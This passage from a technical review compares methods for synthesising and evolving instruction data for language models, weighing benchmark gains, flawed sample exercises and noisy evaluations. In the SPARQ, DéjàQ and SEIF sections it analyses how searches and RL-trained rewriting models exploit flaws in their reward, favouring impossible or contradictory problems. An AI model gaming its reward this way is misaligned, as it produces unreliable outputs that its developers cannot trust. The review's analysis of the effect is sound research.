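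The search uses the score in three ways. First, only the top 75 percent of exercises in each round go on to the next. This is a form of beam search, which keeps only the best candidates at each level. Second, a branch ends if a new exercise scores lower than its parent. Third, the rewriting prompt includes the parent's two scores and a request to exceed both.

The tree could grow to about 125,000 exercises under the 75 percent rule, and Luo and colleagues selected 75,000 of them for training. That is fewer than two candidates for each example kept, far fewer than IDEA-MCTS may need. They still list the extra time as a limitation.

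They trained Qwen2.5-Coder base models and compared them with the instruction-tuned versions that Qwen trained on millions of examples. The table shows some of the results, with the Tree-of-Evolution score first in each pair. The "Plus" tests add many more checks of each program, and LiveCodeBench uses recent problems from programming competitions.

| Size of model | HumanEval-Plus | MBPP-Plus | LiveCodeBench |
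|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 66.5 / 66.5 | 59.3 / 59.4 | 17.3 / 13.0 |
| 7 billion | 80.5 / 84.1 | 69.8 / 71.7 | 34.4 / 34.1 |
| 14 billion | 82.3 / 87.2 | 74.9 / 72.8 | 43.1 / 43.4 |

Across seven tests and three sizes, Tree-of-Evolution led in 11 comparisons, trailed in nine and tied in one. Matching a strong commercial recipe with so little data is a good result, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search, because the two recipes differ in almost everything else.

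A comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model is better controlled, because both methods started from the same snippets and used the same model to write the data. The model scored 77.4 on HumanEval-Plus and 64.8 on MBPP-Plus when trained on data from the programming version of Evol-Instruct. With Tree-of-Evolution data it scored 80.5 and 69.8, which is five more of the 164 HumanEval-Plus problems and 19 more of the 378 in MBPP-Plus. Luo and colleagues did not test the parts of their method separately, so the gain could come from the branching, from dropping weak exercises or from a prompt that includes a score to beat.

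They did test the score itself. Training only on exercises that scored at least 10 gave 78.7 and 68.8 on the two tests, about two points higher than training only on those below 10, which gave 76.8 and 66.9. Training on both together added another one or two points, giving 80.5 and 69.8. The number of examples also affected the results, but irregularly. Relaxing the rule against similar exercises first raised the HumanEval-Plus score to 81.7 and then lowered it to 76.8. Luo and colleagues chose 75,000 examples after seeing these test results, which favours their method slightly.

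The score does not measure whether an exercise is sound, and two of the published exercises have faults. One tree starts from a single-line function that finds a point between two numbers. GPT-4o turned it into an exercise on blending colours, which asks for the midpoint between pure red and pure blue, with each value rounded to the nearest integer. The exact red and blue values are both 127.5, which Python's standard function rounds to 128, but the exercise gives 127 as the expected output.

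The next exercise in the tree is to generate a landscape from random values between 0 and 1. In its example, the highest limit is 0.9, for rock, so a value of 0.95 has no terrain type. The search made the task more interesting, as intended, and the exercise scored higher than its parent despite this gap.

### A tree without a search

*TreeSynth* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree to divide up the subject matter instead of searching for high scores. GPT-4o writes ten varied examples of a task, such as school mathematics, and finds the feature that best separates them, such as the type of number involved. It then lists the feature's other possible values, makes each value a branch, and repeats the process within each branch. At the bottom of the tree, it writes ten examples for every combination of values. The method uses no reward and does not rewrite examples repeatedly, so faults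 cannot accumulate from round to round.

The tree-based data did better than Evol-Instruct in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 66.84 with the tree-based data and 45.34 with Evol-Instruct. However, the tree supplied 100,000 examples, while Evol-Instruct was limited by the few thousand mathematics problems it used as seeds. A better control is plain sampling, in which GPT-4o wrote 100,000 examples from a similar prompt without the tree. Qwen scored 62.76 on MATH with that data, so dividing the subject matter added about four points. With Llama 3.1, the tree's advantage over plain sampling was about six points on MATH and 12 on GSM8K.

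### When search finds the scorer's mistakes

In mathematics, a search can use a reward that depends on solving the problem. Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model rewrite the training problems of MATH and write a solution to each. A 9-billion-parameter student then tried every new problem 16 times. If $r$ is the share of attempts that matched the intended answer, the quality of the problem is

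$$\text{quality} = \begin{cases} 1 - r & \text{if } 0.1 \le r \le 0.9 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The best problems by this measure are those the student rarely solves. The lower limit removes problems it never solves, since many of those are impossible.

The researchers compared unguided rewriting with guided versions. The unguided version always rewrote a random seed. The guided versions added the best new problems to the pool so that later rewrites could build on them, and the most elaborate one also balanced combinations of skills. Each version produced 320,000 problems. The most elaborate version found more combinations of skills, but training on its data raised the student's MATH score from 38 percent to 44, compared with 47 for data from random seeds.

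Havrilla and colleagues suspect that the search exploited a flaw in the quality measure. When the student rarely matches the intended answer, the problem may be hard, or the answer may be wrong. When they checked the answers with a stronger model, problems with higher quality scores were more likely to be invalid. A guided search returns these problems to the pool and rewrites them, which tends to produce more invalid problems. The unguided version also yielded more usable training examples, which may explain part of its lead.

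The same measure was useful after the rewriting was finished. The researchers chose about 32,000 examples, for both quality and diversity, from a pool of unguided rewrites. The student trained on these scored 45.5, up to three points better than with random choices from the pool and close to the 47 it had reached with 500,000 examples. A flawed score did less harm when used to pick from finished problems than when used to decide what to rewrite next. This is why it matters that IDEA-MCTS was not compared with random rewriting followed by selection.

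Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DéjàQ*, ran the search while the student was learning, so that the problems could become harder as it improved. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, also did the rewriting. It trained by reinforcement learning on an archive of problems sorted by setting, such as "scientific" or "environmental". A new problem replaces the current one in its category only if its "learnability" is higher. Learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the student solves the problem, so it is highest when the student succeeds half the time and zero when it never succeeds.

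The student improved from 62.6 to 65.5 percent on a hard set of school problems, while reinforcement learning on the original templates lowered its score to 51.6. On MATH-500, the gain from 68.0 to 69.6 was well within the margin of error. In a test with the untrained student, a stronger model judged 22 percent of the rewritten problems invalid when the rewriting changed only the setting, and 44 percent when it could also add irrelevant details or change the mathematics.

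At first, problems with high learnability were more likely to be valid, but after the student was trained, they were more likely to be invalid. Röpke and colleagues suggest that a strong student solves most of the sound problems easily, so more of the problems that still seem difficult are flawed. A reward that works at the start of a search can therefore become misleading later, even if its formula stays the same.

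One of their results counts against the idea that faults build up over many rounds. When they rewrote 200 problems ten times in a row without selection, later rewrites were no more likely to be invalid than earlier ones. Formatting errors ended some chains early, which removed some of the worst cases. Each rewrite also came with an answer, so the model could correct an earlier mistake if it detected one.

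*SEIF* (2026) uses a reward to train the rewriting model instead of searching separately for each seed. Another model checks whether the new instruction is valid and free of conflicts, and if it fails, the reward is zero. If it passes, the student answers it, a judge estimates how far the answer satisfies the instruction, and the reward is one minus that estimate. The rewriting model thus learns to write valid instructions that the student cannot yet follow.

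Unlike the reward in IDEA-MCTS, this reward includes a validity check, but the whole method depends on that check. No answer can fully satisfy an instruction that contradicts itself, so a contradiction that gets past the check can earn a high reward. The latest version of the student performs the check, so the contradictions it fails to notice earn the rewriting model especially high rewards.

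## Can better prompts or explicit targets steer the rewriting?

A tree search scores rewrites as it goes, which can take dozens of model calls for each instruction. Deciding the rules beforehand takes less compute. A developer can improve the rewriting model's prompt or set an explicit target for each instruction, such as the number of skills the new version must combine.

### Auto Evol-Instruct

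People designed WizardLM's operations, and an operation that suits one subject may not suit another. A demand for a faster algorithm makes a programming exercise harder but has no place in a request for a poem. Zeng and colleagues therefore had language models work out the operations. Their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, starts from the general prompt they used for the 200 arithmetic problems, which leaves the model to plan its own changes. A second model, the optimizer, then improves this prompt in a loop:

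1. The rewriting model applies the current prompt to 10 randomly drawn instructions.
2. The optimizer reads the successive versions of each instruction, picks out the cases that went wrong and gives reasons.
3. The optimizer amends the prompt to prevent those faults. It carries out steps 2 and 3 five times with some randomness, which produces five candidate prompts.
4. The rewriting model tries each candidate on a development set of 50 instructions and answers the results. The candidate with the lowest failure rate becomes the next prompt.

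As before, the failure rate is the share of responses that contain wording that signals failure, such as "please provide". The loop ends after 10 steps by default, or sooner if the failure rate stops falling. The rewriting model then applies the final prompt to the whole data set.

The loop takes about 6,120 model calls, whatever the size of the data set. GSM8K has about 7,000 problems, so the loop adds less than one call per problem, whereas IDEA-MCTS could make up to 75 rewrites per seed.

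Zeng and colleagues trained a small and a large base model on each of three rewritten sets: 10,000 ShareGPT conversations for the two chat tests, the GSM8K problems, and 20,000 programming instructions for HumanEval.

| Student | Training data | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Seeds | 6.88 | 84.08 | 56.90 | 57.90 |
| Small | Evol-Instruct | 6.80 | 86.67 | 63.15 | 61.59 |
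| Small | Auto Evol-Instruct | 7.51 | 84.41 | 70.74 | 65.85 |
| Large | Seeds | 7.65 | 87.98 | 70.60 | 72.00 |
| Large | Evol-Instruct | 7.76 | 89.50 | 79.15 | 73.20 |
| Large | Auto Evol-Instruct | 8.09 | 91.37 | 82.49 | 77.40 |

Auto Evol-Instruct came first in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is the small model on AlpacaEval, where it barely beat the seed data and fell below ordinary Evol-Instruct. Ordinary Evol-Instruct ranked last for the same model on MT-Bench, the other chat test. The AlpacaEval gap between the two rewriting methods is about 18 prompts out of 805, which could be noise. The clearest gain is on GSM8K, where the small model solved about 100 more problems with Auto Evol-Instruct than with ordinary Evol-Instruct, although this lead was much smaller when GPT-3.5 did the rewriting.

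### How much does optimizing the prompt add?

Zeng and colleagues also tested the starting prompt without any optimization, using GPT-3.5 as the rewriting model.

| Prompt | MT-Bench | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 6.31 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Starting prompt | 6.60 | 62.7 | 62.2 |
| Optimized prompt | 6.71 | 64.4 | 64.0 |

The human-written starting prompt accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gain over Evol-Instruct on MT-Bench and about 40 percent on GSM8K and HumanEval. Optimizing the prompt added 0.11 points on MT-Bench, 22 solved problems out of 1,319 on GSM8K and three out of 164 on HumanEval.

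When the researchers started with a bare request for a more complex version, optimization raised the GSM8K score from 59.4 to 62.7. This gain is larger, but it only brought the bare prompt level with the hand-written general prompt before optimization, so writing a good prompt by hand helped about as much as running the whole optimization loop.

Having several candidates to choose from seems to matter. With one candidate per step, the GSM8K score was 62.7, the same as with no optimization, and with nine it was 65.0. But the choice depends on a noisy measurement. If a prompt's true failure rate is 10 percent, the standard error of a rate measured on 50 instructions is

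$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{50}} \approx 0.042$$

or about four percentage points. If the errors are independent, a prompt that fails 10 percent of the time will look at least as good as one that fails 5 percent of the time in about 22 percent of comparisons. And if all five candidates have a true rate of 10 percent, the lowest measured rate will average about 5 percent, so the loop can appear to halve the failure rate without improving anything. Using the same 50 instructions for every candidate probably reduces this problem but does not remove it.

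The failure rate also favours prompts that make only small changes, because a nearly unchanged instruction gets an ordinary answer and counts as a success. To guard against this, the optimizer's prompts tell it to look for rewrites that did not become more complex and to ensure that an amended prompt adds at least as much complexity as the old one. But the choice among the five candidates depends on the failure rate alone.

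Two of the published examples suggest that these safeguards are weak. In the Natalia's clips problem, the improved prompt removes the pompous wording quoted earlier and adds a phrase about "considering the changing quantities each month", but the solution is still 48 + 24. In another problem, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of the nine cost $1.50 each, and the others cost $5.50 more each. The improved version gives the higher price directly as $7, which saves the solver an addition. Both rewrites are clearer than the earlier ones, but neither is harder than the original problem.

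### Why did more optimization make things worse?

In a further test on GSM8K, the student's score rose with the number of optimization steps up to 12, then fell rapidly. Zeng and colleagues suggest that over-optimization adds unnecessary material to the prompt, and the prompt did grow as optimization went on. The first revision told the model to identify a problem's variables, constants, operations and conditions, and consider how to make each more complex. The second added a warning against irrelevant concepts. By step 12, the prompt also included a consistency check and a test of whether the problem was solvable.

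However, the published prompts for steps 12 and 15 differ by only one sentence, which has the model revise if the complexity drops at any stage. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the rapid decline, unless the extra push towards complexity counteracted the earlier warnings. Chance may also have contributed, since a GSM8K score near 64 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

A more general weakness is that the loop minimizes the failure rate, not the student's errors. Once all the candidates rarely trigger the failure rules, the differences between them are mostly noise, but the optimizer keeps changing the prompt. The researchers found the turning point by training students on the results, the compute-heavy test that the failure rate is supposed to replace.

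### Tag-Evol

Auto Evol-Instruct ends with one prompt for the whole data set. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tag-Evol*, gave each instruction its own targets instead, in the form of knowledge tags like those of InsTag. The method has three steps:

1. A model tags the seeds. For each one it first names general aspects, such as "required skill" or "data structure", and then specific tags under each aspect. This produced about 20 times as many different tags as InsTag's own prompt.
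2. For each seed, the program draws a batch of candidate tags from the pool and sets a budget, which is the number of tags to add.
3. The rewriting model selects that many tags that suit the instruction, plans how to work them in, rewrites the instruction and reviews it. The word limit rises with the budget, to 20 added words per tag.

One of the paper's examples starts from "Sixteen is 64% of what number?", with a budget of two. The model chose "exponentiation" and "geometry". In its version, the side of a square is 64 percent of a certain number and the area is 256, and the task is to find the number. The solver first needs the side, $\sqrt{256} = 16$, and then divides:

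$$\frac{16}{0.64} = 25$$

The rewriting adds one necessary step to the solution and leaves the answer unchanged, as intended.

The tags don't always fit so well. Another seed instruction is to reverse a string. With the tags "duplicate", "regex" and "java", the task becomes writing a Java program that reverses a string "while excluding vowels" and leaves no repeated characters side by side. It is unclear whether the vowels should be removed or left in place. With a single tag for basic calculation, the task is to reverse the string and "multiply its length by 2", which is arbitrary and unclear.

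Evol-Instruct makes instructions harder over successive rounds. Tag-Evol makes three versions directly from each seed, so a fault in one version cannot carry over into another. The three versions have budgets of one, three and five tags in mathematics, and three, five and seven in programming.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three base models. Qwen2.5-72B rewrote all the instructions and wrote all the responses, so differences between the students should come from the instructions. The table gives the average of seven scores.

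| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 33.9 | 41.6 | 59.0 |
| Evol-Instruct | 40.0 | 47.4 | 59.0 |
| Auto Evol-Instruct | 41.4 | 48.0 | 60.4 |
| Tag-Evol | 43.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |

Tag-Evol beat Auto Evol-Instruct on 19 of the 21 individual scores and tied on the other two, though many of the gaps are small. The averages should be read with caution because they count IFEval twice, under strict and lenient marking, and give MT-Bench little weight because it is scored out of ten. Auto Evol-Instruct may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers used its published prompt from step 12 for chat and programming as well as mathematics, but that prompt was optimized on GSM8K and therefore mentions variables and constants.

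A specific target also seems to make the results depend less on the choice of rewriting model. In a test on GSM8K, ordinary Evol-Instruct scored 68.3 with a 7-billion-parameter rewriting model and 66.1 with a 72-billion-parameter one, the same pattern that Hui and colleagues found. Tag-Evol with the best tag pool scored 69.2 and 69.3, respectively.

It is less certain whether the budget controls difficulty. On a sample of 50 instructions, the average InsTag count rose from 2.12 for the seeds to 2.44, 2.96 and 3.28 at the three budgets. Three rounds of Evol-Instruct gave 2.38, 2.30 and 2.44. A larger budget therefore raises the count, but the largest, five or seven tags, raised it by only 1.2. InsTag's labels are broader than the injected tags, so one label may cover several of them. Some injected tags may also have made little difference to the task.

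### When ordinary rewriting adds nothing

The Evol-Instruct data added about six points for Mistral and Llama 3 but nothing for Qwen2.5, the strongest of the three models, even though the data contained three times as many examples as the seeds. None of Qwen2.5's seven scores changed by more than 1.1 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 already had the knowledge in the seeds, so instruction tuning shaped how it responds more than it taught it skills. The mathematics scores fit this explanation. After training on the seeds alone, Qwen2.5 solved 87.4 percent of GSM8K and Mistral solved 58.1 percent, so rewritten problems that are hard for Mistral may be easy for Qwen2.5.

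Mastery does not explain the IFEval scores as easily. After training on the seeds, Qwen2.5 scored only 48.4 under lenient marking, so it had plenty of room to improve. Standard rewriting left that score unchanged, while Auto Evol-Instruct raised it to 52.3 and Tag-Evol to 54.0. Qwen2.5 could therefore still learn from harder instructions, but standard rewriting did not produce ones that helped.

Tag-Evol attributes its better results to using tags from a common pool, which combine knowledge from different seeds, while other methods rewrite one seed at a time. This may be part of the reason, but Auto Evol-Instruct also rewrites one seed at a time and still added 1.4 points on average.

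Most of the evidence for Evol-Instruct comes from older LLaMA and Mistral models, so it probably overstates the benefit for stronger ones. But the Qwen2.5 result comes from a single experiment, and *Evolutionary Task Discovery* reports that Evol-Instruct data raised the average score of the newer Qwen3-4B from 39.1 to 41.2 on five tests of mathematics and programming. The baseline was the model before any further training, rather than a model trained on the seeds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewriting.

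### Adding nodes to a tree

An earlier method, *Tree-Instruct* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), tries to control an instruction's difficulty by setting how many nodes are added to its semantic tree. The tree's nodes are the instruction's main words, and its branches show how they relate. GPT-4 builds the tree, adds the chosen number of nodes, all nouns or verbs, and turns the new tree back into a sentence. It does all this in one prompt, with no parser to count the nodes.

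The researchers expected the tree to keep the rewrites on topic, because new words have to attach to the existing structure instead of being added at the end. GPT-4 rated how consistent the rewrites were with the originals at 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for WizardLM's "deepen" operation.

A rewrite can stay on the subject without making the task harder. The paper's main example starts from a phrase about implementing strategies to reduce air pollution. With ten added nodes, the instruction specifies cutting emissions from factories and vehicles, monitoring them with special equipment and enforcing regulations. The response could have supplied these strategies, so the rewrite gives away part of the answer. The "deepen" operation did worse on the same phrase, adding "cutting-edge quantum and classical scientific principles".

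Zhao and colleagues rewrote 1,000 Alpaca instructions at three settings and trained LLaMA 2 on each version, with responses by GPT-4.

| Training data | Total tokens | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seeds | 186,000 | 46.0 |
| 4,000 seeds | 757,000 | 55.9 |
| 1,000 "deepen" rewrites | 557,000 | 64.2 |
| 1,000 rewrites, 3 nodes | 386,000 | 59.5 |
| 1,000 rewrites, 6 nodes | 547,000 | 66.4 |
| 1,000 rewrites, 10 nodes | 609,000 | 72.7 |

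The score rose with every setting. Extra training tokens cannot explain all of this, since 4,000 seeds contain more tokens than any rewritten set and gave a lower score than all of them. But the comparison does not control for the judge's preference for long answers. The seeds average about 190 tokens per example and the ten-node rewrites about 610, so the student trained on the rewrites learned to write longer answers. The lead over "deepen" at a similar number of tokens is only 2.2 points, which is within the noise.

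The researchers also tested whether a student should begin with easy instructions. Training on three, then six, then ten nodes gave a score of 71.0, the reverse order gave 65.1, and a mixture gave 62.6. Training on the ten-node set throughout gave 72.7, so starting with easier versions did not help. The order may matter mainly because a student most closely imitates the data it saw last.

### Do the gains hold up in other hands?

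Each of these papers found its own method best, so a fairer test is how a method performs as a baseline in someone else's paper. In *TAG-INSTRUCT*, Zhu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on 5,000 Alpaca seeds, with Llama 3 8B as the student. A small and a large teacher model produced the data. The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores here are corrected for answer length.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, 8B teacher | Arena-Hard, 8B teacher | AlpacaEval 2.0, 72B teacher | Arena-Hard, 72B teacher |
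|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 12.3 | 16.8 | 36.3 | 38.7 |
| Auto Evol-Instruct | 11.5 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 35.6 |
| Tree-Instruct | 10.9 | 16.6 | 32.7 | 33.6 |
| TAG-INSTRUCT | 19.5 | 22.1 | 42.8 | 41.2 |

Neither Auto Evol-Instruct nor Tree-Instruct beat ordinary Evol-Instruct in any column, though with the small teacher, the differences between the three are within the noise, and both newer methods did slightly better on MT-Bench. Without the correction for length, the order of the three on AlpacaEval is reversed, with Tree-Instruct at 10.5, Auto Evol-Instruct at 10.2 and Evol-Instruct at 9.9. One would expect this reversal if part of the newer methods' advantage came from longer answers.

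Hui and colleagues compared WizardLM's operations with the starting prompt from Auto Evol-Instruct, using two rewriting models and the same three Llama students. Their results suggest that the prompt's effect depends on the subject. The Auto Evol-Instruct prompt gave the higher score in 11 of 12 comparisons in mathematics but in only two of 12 in programming. They did not optimize the prompt, so the full method might do better. But Wang and colleagues used an optimized prompt and also found no clear gain in programming, with two wins, three losses and a tie.

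### Choosing the target

TAG-INSTRUCT also adds tags to an instruction, but it trains a model to propose the most useful ones. A request for a web page listing books and authors might gain "responsive design", which adds real work, instead of "simple styling", which adds little. Zhu and colleagues estimate the usefulness of tag $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{j \in D_i} |y_j|$$

where $D_i$ is the set of existing examples with that tag and $|y_j|$ is the length of a response in tokens. A tag is therefore useful if it tends to go with long responses. This is a crude target, but it worked better than choosing tags at random. Instructions built from pairs of high-scoring tags gave 20.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 14.9 for random pairs, with responses only 12 percent longer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that length may miss some aspects of complexity and that they have no explicit filter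 for incoherent combinations.

Programming allows more concrete targets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoder*, extracted features such as data types and control flow from existing code, arranged them in a tree and had a model extend it from 5,000 features to 140,000. A program then samples a branch of a chosen depth and breadth, and a model writes a task that uses a compatible selection of its features. A small branch gives a single function, and a large one gives a project with several files. To keep common features from dominating, the sampling replaces each feature's share $p_i$ with

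$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/t}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/t}}$$

With $t = 2$, for example, shares of 90 and 10 percent become 75 and 25. The 7-billion-parameter EpiCoder averaged 59.0 across nine programming scores, compared with 57.0 for Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the same base model. Its largest lead was 7.4 points, on a set of hard problems. The two models' training data differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tree.

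*Evolutionary Task Discovery* separates the skills a task requires from the size of the problem. One operation keeps the skill and raises an attribute such as input size or tree depth. Another searches for combinations of skills that have not yet occurred together. On the five tests mentioned above, one iteration raised Qwen3-4B's score to 42.3, about a point more than Evol-Instruct, and three iterations raised it to 45.2. *Micius-Flash* similarly sets the difficulty of engineering questions by the number of linked facts and reasoning steps between them.

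All these settings describe the task, but difficulty also depends on the model attempting it. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) records complexity, the number of constraints in an instruction, separately from difficulty, which it measures by the share of a model's attempts that succeed. Its difficulty levels run from "easy" at 37.5 to 50 percent down to "very hard" at 12.5 percent or less. Adding a constraint that the model would have met anyway raises complexity but doesn't change difficulty. *ChemOrch* (2025) predicts difficulty without any attempts, using a model trained partly on chemists' ratings from 1 to 5. This model also generates an explanation of why an instruction is easy or hard.

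A fixed target can go out of date as the student improves. *Evolutionary Task Discovery* therefore keeps only tasks that the current student solves on some attempts but not all, and *SEIF* makes instructions harder as training proceeds. *SEIF* raised the IFEval score of the developer's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B by 4.7 points.

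## Can automatic checks and source documents keep the instructions sound?

A better prompt or an explicit target specifies what the rewriting model should change, but the same model still has to check whether the result makes sense. That check can instead come from a second model, a program that tests answers, or a document that people wrote for some other purpose.

### Screening for unreasonable constraints

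In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, the UTU Team builds instructions from constraints that each come with a test. Some constraints, such as a required keyword, come from templates with a short program that can test any response. Others, such as writing in the tone of Confucius, come with a question for an LLM judge.

A fixed check removed known conflicts between template constraints before they were combined. For example, a rule about how the first paragraph must start can clash with a rule about what must surround the whole reply. The check still let through requests such as one for a very short answer in four sections. The UTU Team therefore listed seven typical faults, had a language model look for them, and kept only the instructions that passed.

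A list of conflicting pairs cannot catch every contradiction. Suppose an answer must have exactly three sentences, at least ten words in each sentence and no more than 25 words in all. Any two of these requirements are compatible, but all three together are impossible to meet. An LLM judge might detect this, or might miss it by not doing the arithmetic. A single response that meets every requirement would prove that they are compatible, and for programming tasks a computer can verify such a response.

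### Proving that a task has a solution

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution*, add constraints to programming problems and require a working solution after every addition. They start from 1,565 problems with known solutions and 27 constraint templates, such as "Variable names must start with prefix ..." or a limit on the number of loops. Each template has a checker that reads the structure of a program without running it. The method then repeats four steps:

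1. A tree search proposes three constraint templates.
2. A language model picks a compatible and demanding one, fills in its blanks and edits the current solution to satisfy it.
3. The checkers test the edited solution against every constraint so far, and unit tests confirm that the program still gives correct outputs. If the solution fails, the new constraint does not count.
4. The student tries the problem several times. If some attempts give wrong outputs and some break a constraint, the problem joins the training set. Otherwise it goes back for another constraint.

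The search counts a problem as a success when the student fails to solve it. Without a safeguard, this would favour impossible problems, as it may have done in IDEA-MCTS and SPARQ. Here every problem comes with a solution that passes all the tests, so the student cannot be failing because the problem is impossible.

The proof covers the constraints as the checkers interpret them, but a reader may interpret them differently. The prompt for step 2 gives an example of two incompatible rules: use exactly one list comprehension (a compact way to build a list, which contains the word "for") and use no "for" loops. Yet a published problem about abundant numbers requires a list comprehension and forbids "for" loops. The reference solution passes because the checker counts only loops written as separate statements. After the last round, a language model rephrases the constraints and sometimes merges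 them, but the procedure does not test the new wording.

A solvable problem can still be pointless. One published example asks for a program that decides whether a list can be rearranged into a palindrome. Its eight constraints include a ban on the function "sum", a required match statement and a required global variable called "palindrome_check_enabled". The reference solution follows all three and runs to more than 20 lines, for a task that normally takes two or three. Like Nedy's blindfold, most of the constraints add things to keep track of without changing the problem.

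Huang and colleagues recognise this fault. When they selected 530 problems for a new benchmark, human reviewers kept only those whose constraints led to a usefully different solution. The 4,241 training problems did not go through that review.

Training used reinforcement learning. The table shows the results on IFEvalCode, a benchmark of programming tasks with constraints, before and after three generations of data. An LLM judge decided whether the programs met the constraints.

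| Student | All constraints met, before | After | Constraints met and program correct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 28.0 | 61.4 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| Seed-Coder 8B | 46.7 | 61.0 | 29.0 | 31.4 |

Both student models learned to follow many more constraints, but the number of fully correct answers rose much less. Among the programs that met every constraint, the share that also worked fell from 54 to 42 percent for Qwen and from 62 to 52 percent for Seed-Coder. The models mostly learned to follow the rules about form that the data adds to the original problems.

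### A rule against drift

The same paper has a second safeguard, for the constraint templates themselves. After each generation, a language model replaces the three templates that the student finds easiest with stricter ones. Its prompt contains these rules:

- Any program that satisfies the new constraint must also satisfy the old one. Logicians call this subsumption.
- The new constraint may add at most one requirement, and a program must be able to check it by analysing code.
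- Every example solution that passed the old constraint must fail the new one, for a general reason and not because of a particular name or number in it.

Write $S(c)$ for the set of programs that satisfy constraint $c$. If every rewrite obeys the first rule, then after $n$ rewrites

$$S(c_n) \subseteq S(c_{n-1}) \subseteq \dots \subseteq S(c_0)$$

so the original requirement survives any number of rounds. In a random walk, by contrast, each step can undo part of an earlier one.

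For example, one constraint requires variable names to be in snake case, such as "total_sum". A published rewrite keeps the prescribed style but also requires names to contain a digit, so "total_sum" fails and "total_sum_1" passes. Everything that passes the new rule also passes the old one. If the model had instead replaced the rule with one about the language of comments, a program could satisfy the new rule without using snake case, which would break subsumption.

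The idea also applies to ordinary instructions. The rewrite that dropped the dog, the cat and the ant breaks the first rule, because a response could sort other objects and never mention these three. The pompous version of Natalia's problem obeys the first rule but breaks the third, because the old answer, 72, is still correct.

But the rules do not block useless additions. For example, a rewrite that asks for the Baltic states to be named with excitement passes because a response to it also answers the original question. The digit rule is also a useless addition because it makes names worse without making programs harder to write. Old solutions fail it mainly because nobody had asked their author for digits.

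Subsumption is also requested in the prompt but not verified. The model must explain why its new constraint subsumes the old one and supply two programs that satisfy the new one. Those programs show that the new constraint can be satisfied, but two examples cannot show that every program satisfying it also satisfies the old one. A stronger test would run both checkers on a large collection of programs and look for any that pass the new checker but fail the old one.

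The experiments don't clearly show how much these rewrites help. When Huang and colleagues kept the original templates throughout, Seed-Coder scored half a point higher on IFEvalCode but 4.6 points lower on the CodeIF benchmark. This change also removed the operation that merges templates that are hard in combination. The corresponding results for Qwen look unreliable because the row for one reduced version of the method is identical to the full method's results elsewhere in the paper.

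### What agreement between answers can show

Many useful instructions have no program that can verify a solution. Xu, Samia and Liu (2026), in *DS²-INSTRUCT*, use consistency as a substitute. Given only a description of a task, such as medical exam questions, their method collects keywords from the field and writes questions about them at six levels of thinking, from recall to creation. Qwen2.5-72B then answers each question $N$ times. The share of responses that agree with answer $y$ is

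$$V(y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{m=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\mathrm{ans}(y_m) = \mathrm{ans}(y)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{ans}$ extracts the final answer from a response, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If even the most common answer falls below a threshold, the question is probably ambiguous or badly worded, and the method drops it. The most common answer becomes the training response for the questions that remain.

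Agreement shows that a model interprets and answers a question consistently, but not that its interpretation is right. In the restaurant order with two prices for chicken, a model that always uses the later price will give consistent answers, as will a model that has learned a false medical fact. The filter also tends to remove hard questions along with faulty ones. If the threshold is one half, a sound but difficult question fails when the model reaches the right answer in only four of ten attempts. The filter needs short final answers that a program can compare, so it does not suit a request for a story.

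One author checked a sample of 500 pairs. For data imitating GSM8K, 96.8 percent of the instructions and 91.3 percent of the responses were valid. For medical questions, the figures were 92.4 and 94.9 percent. Nearly 9 percent of the mathematics responses were thus faulty even after a majority vote. The shares of valid instructions are high for synthetic data, but the paper gives no figures for the discarded questions, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

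Students trained on 6,000 examples for each task did better than students trained on three other kinds of synthetic data. Over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 55.0, against 53.1 for the best alternative and 48.9 with no training. Llama 3 rose much further, from 14.3 to 42.8. Part of that rise must come from learning how to present an answer, because the untrained Llama scored 12.5 percent on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions where guessing gives 25 percent. In a separate test with Mistral, removing the consistency step lowered scores on all four data sets. The vote in that step also chooses the response, so the benefit may come partly from better answers as well as better questions.

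### Tasks that adapt to the student

Consistent answers from a strong model suggest that a task is sound, but *Evolutionary Task Discovery* uses a program for this check instead. It treats inconsistent answers from the student model as a sign that the student still has something to learn from the task. Each task consists of a Python program, an input and the program's output. The student is given part of this and must supply the rest, by predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing the program from a description and some examples.

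The method starts with 56 programming skills, such as binary search, and runs in a loop:

1. OpenAI's o4-mini writes a program for each skill.
2. It makes ten variants of each program by raising attributes such as the size of the input.
3. It writes programs that combine skills not yet found together.
4. A fitness check decides which tasks to keep.
5. The student trains on them by reinforcement learning, and the next round tests new tasks against the improved student.

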